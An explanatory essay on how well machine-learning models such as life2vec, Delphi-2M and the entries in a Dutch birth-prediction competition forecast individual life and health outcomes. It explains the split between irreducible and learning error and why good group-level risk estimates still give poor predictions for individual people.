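In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. The best model had predicted a grade point average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. Charles attended school online and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could supervise him. During the term those grades covered, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered. The data ended when he was nine, so no algorithm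 could have learned from them that he would work in the basement that term.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here X is everything in a person's record, Y is the real outcome and f(X) is the prediction. E(Y | X) is the average outcome among all people with exactly the same record. The first part, *irreducible error*, comes from differences between people with identical records. The second, *learning error*, comes from estimating E(Y | X) wrongly.

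Suppose children with the same record as Charles averaged a grade of 3.00. Then the model's prediction was 0.15 too high for such children, and Charles's grade was another 1.25 below their average. Nobody can calculate how the error really splits between these two parts, because no other child is likely to share all 12,942 of his answers.

Irreducible error can come from events after the record ends, like Charles's move to the basement, or from facts that nobody recorded. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was small. Records can also be too coarse. Asked about her relationship with her mother, Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest available answer, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. These explanations come from hindsight, and other children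 with similar troubles may have kept their grades up.

Learning error is large because there are so many possible records. Even if every fact were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations. If an expert cut each record to 1,000 facts and let only pairs of them interact, a model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from the records of about 2,000 children.

Adding records of more people reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding more facts about each person reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because there are more combinations of facts to learn.

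### A life as a sequence of events

In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer called life2vec on Denmark's national registers. After filtering, the data covered about 3.25 million residents and recorded their jobs, pay, places of residence and hospital contacts from 2008 to 2015.

The researchers turned each record into a short "sentence" in an artificial language of 2,043 words. A payment might become the four words "banking", "Køge" (a Danish town), "income level 95" and "manager", along with the date and the person's age. The network first learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether events were in the right order. It received the 100 income levels as arbitrary symbols, but its internal representations of them ended up ordered from lowest to highest. It had learned something about how Danish society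 is organized, much as Othello-GPT learned the board from arbitrary symbols for squares.

To predict an outcome for one person, life2vec weights each word in the sequence and combines the words into a single vector of 280 numbers, called a person-summary. Savcisens and colleagues trained the network further for each outcome, so a summary is tailored to one prediction more than it is a general model of the person. For example, a summary for predicting death keeps different information from one for predicting a change of address.

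The main test was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* put the accuracy at more than 78%. This is a balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for people who died and people who lived. Guessing that everyone will survive would score 50% on this measure, although the magazine noted that such a guess is quite accurate at these ages.

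The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* reports a balanced accuracy of 78.8% for life2vec, 77.8% for an older type of neural network, and 55.5% for actuarial life tables. On a stricter measure that resembles a correlation, life2vec had a larger lead over the older network, 0.41 to 0.37. Even so, most of the improvement over life tables seems to come from the records rather than from life2vec's transformer.

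Adding more kinds of information also improved the predictions. Balanced accuracy was 73.7% with basic employment records, 76.4% with details of the person's job and industry added, and 78.8% with health records as well. Life2vec still failed to predict some deaths. The researchers looked at five people who died even though their predicted risk of death was among the lowest. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack.

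Predictions of personality were much weaker. Savcisens and colleagues used the records to predict people's answers to ten questions about extraversion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores stayed below about 0.25.

### Rolling a medical history forward

Delphi-2M predicts the next event in a medical history, so it can also simulate a possible future one event at a time. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project. Each history lists which of 1,256 possible diagnoses the person received and the age at which each first appeared. It also includes sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.

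The network outputs a rate for every disease and for death. Suppose the rates for a woman of 60 add up to 0.5 events a year, including 0.01 for diabetes. Her next event should then come after about two years on average (1/0.5), with a 2% chance that it will be diabetes (0.01/0.5). To simulate her future, a program draws an event and a date at random according to these rates, adds them to her history and runs the network again.

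Shmatko and colleagues measured Delphi-2M's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a person who later received a diagnosis than to someone of the same sex and similar age who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 across diseases for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It averaged 0.67 on Danish records without retraining.

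Accuracy also varied by disease. Delphi-2M was about as good as standard clinical risk scores at predicting cardiovascular disease and dementia, but worse than a single blood test at predicting diabetes. It scored 0.97 for death, partly because many people die soon after a serious diagnosis that is already in their records.

The researchers then simulated one future from age 60 for each of more than 63,000 people left out of the training data. For the group as a whole, the simulated rates of disease at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. For individuals, only 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year and less than 14% after 20 years, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone.

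Comparing one simulated future with what actually happened to a person is a harsh test, because even a simulator with perfect probabilities would often fail it. If a woman's true chance of a disease is 10%, a simulated future in which she gets it will be wrong nine times out of ten. Still, the test shows how little we can learn about a particular person from one simulated future.

Delphi-2M also learned patterns that come from how the records were collected. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher in people who already had some other hospital record. Some of the difference reflects real illness, but some arises because UK Biobank had no hospital data for certain people. The training objective of a network trained on records doesn't separate patterns in people's lives from patterns in the record-keeping, so the network models both.

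### What more records add

Delphi-2M's predictions improved with more training data. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) found the same on a far larger scale with the Comet models, which learned from 115 billion medical events. Larger models and more data lowered prediction error by predictable amounts, and models with lower error also did better on clinical predictions.

*LifeSentence* (2026) applies a language model to life histories from long-running surveys. The model correctly predicted both the next event in a person's life and the age at which it happened 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model. Some of these events, such as finishing a stage of education, happen at similar ages for most people. All the models were less accurate for people between the ages of 20 and 30, when lives change most.

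*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test, a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained on register data for about 4 million people, going back to 1995. Others trained on a detailed survey with known outcomes for only 987 people.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine two figures. Precision is the share of predicted parents who did have a child, and recall is the share of actual parents whom the model identified. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, so its score was

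2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / (0.55 + 0.64) ≈ 0.59.

| Basis of the prediction | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intention to have children | not recorded | 0.64 |
| Transformer trained on life sequences | 0.57 | not reported |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 0.57 | not reported |
| Best model (decision trees) | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

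The two columns aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when Sivak and colleagues ran both of the best models on the same people, the register model still had the larger error. People's answers about whether and when they intended to have children were more useful for predicting births than decades of administrative records about them.

The register model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people, although 4 million were available. This suggests that learning error was no longer the main problem, at least for this type of model. The competition took place in 2024, and a newer model might extract more from the same records. However, very different methods reached similar scores, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

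Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating people whose age, partnership and intentions were known exactly. The only uncertainty left was whether a couple conceived in a given month, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. The range in the table depends mainly on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The true ceiling is probably lower, because couples also separate, lose jobs and change their minds.

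### Good odds for a group, poor guesses for a person

A model can estimate risks well and still predict poorly what one person will do. Among 1,000 people like those in the Dutch registers, about 150 will have a child within three years. The best register model predicts that about 173 of the 1,000 will have a child and is correct for 96 of them. About 54 of the other 827 also have a child.

The birth rate is therefore about 55% in the first group and 6.5% in the second. This difference would be very useful to someone planning maternity services, but anyone who told each of the 173 people that they would have a child would be wrong almost half the time.

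The gap is even wider for rare events. Shmatko and colleagues describe a patient who was diagnosed with pancreatic cancer at age 68. By then, earlier digestive diseases had raised the model's estimate of the patient's risk 19-fold. If the usual risk at that age were 1 in 2,500 a year, this patient's would have been about 1 in 130. The model had identified someone at unusually high risk, but the best single prediction for the coming year would still have been "no cancer".

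Risk estimates can also be too weak to separate people. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tested several machine-learning models that used social and demographic facts to predict how long people lived. The best model explained only 1.3% of the variation, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years.

Savcisens and colleagues say that life2vec is not a tool for judging particular people. Shmatko and colleagues suggest using models like Delphi-2M to choose whom to invite for screening, or to estimate how much disease a region will have in 10 or 20 years. Errors about individuals matter less for a regional estimate because many cancel out.
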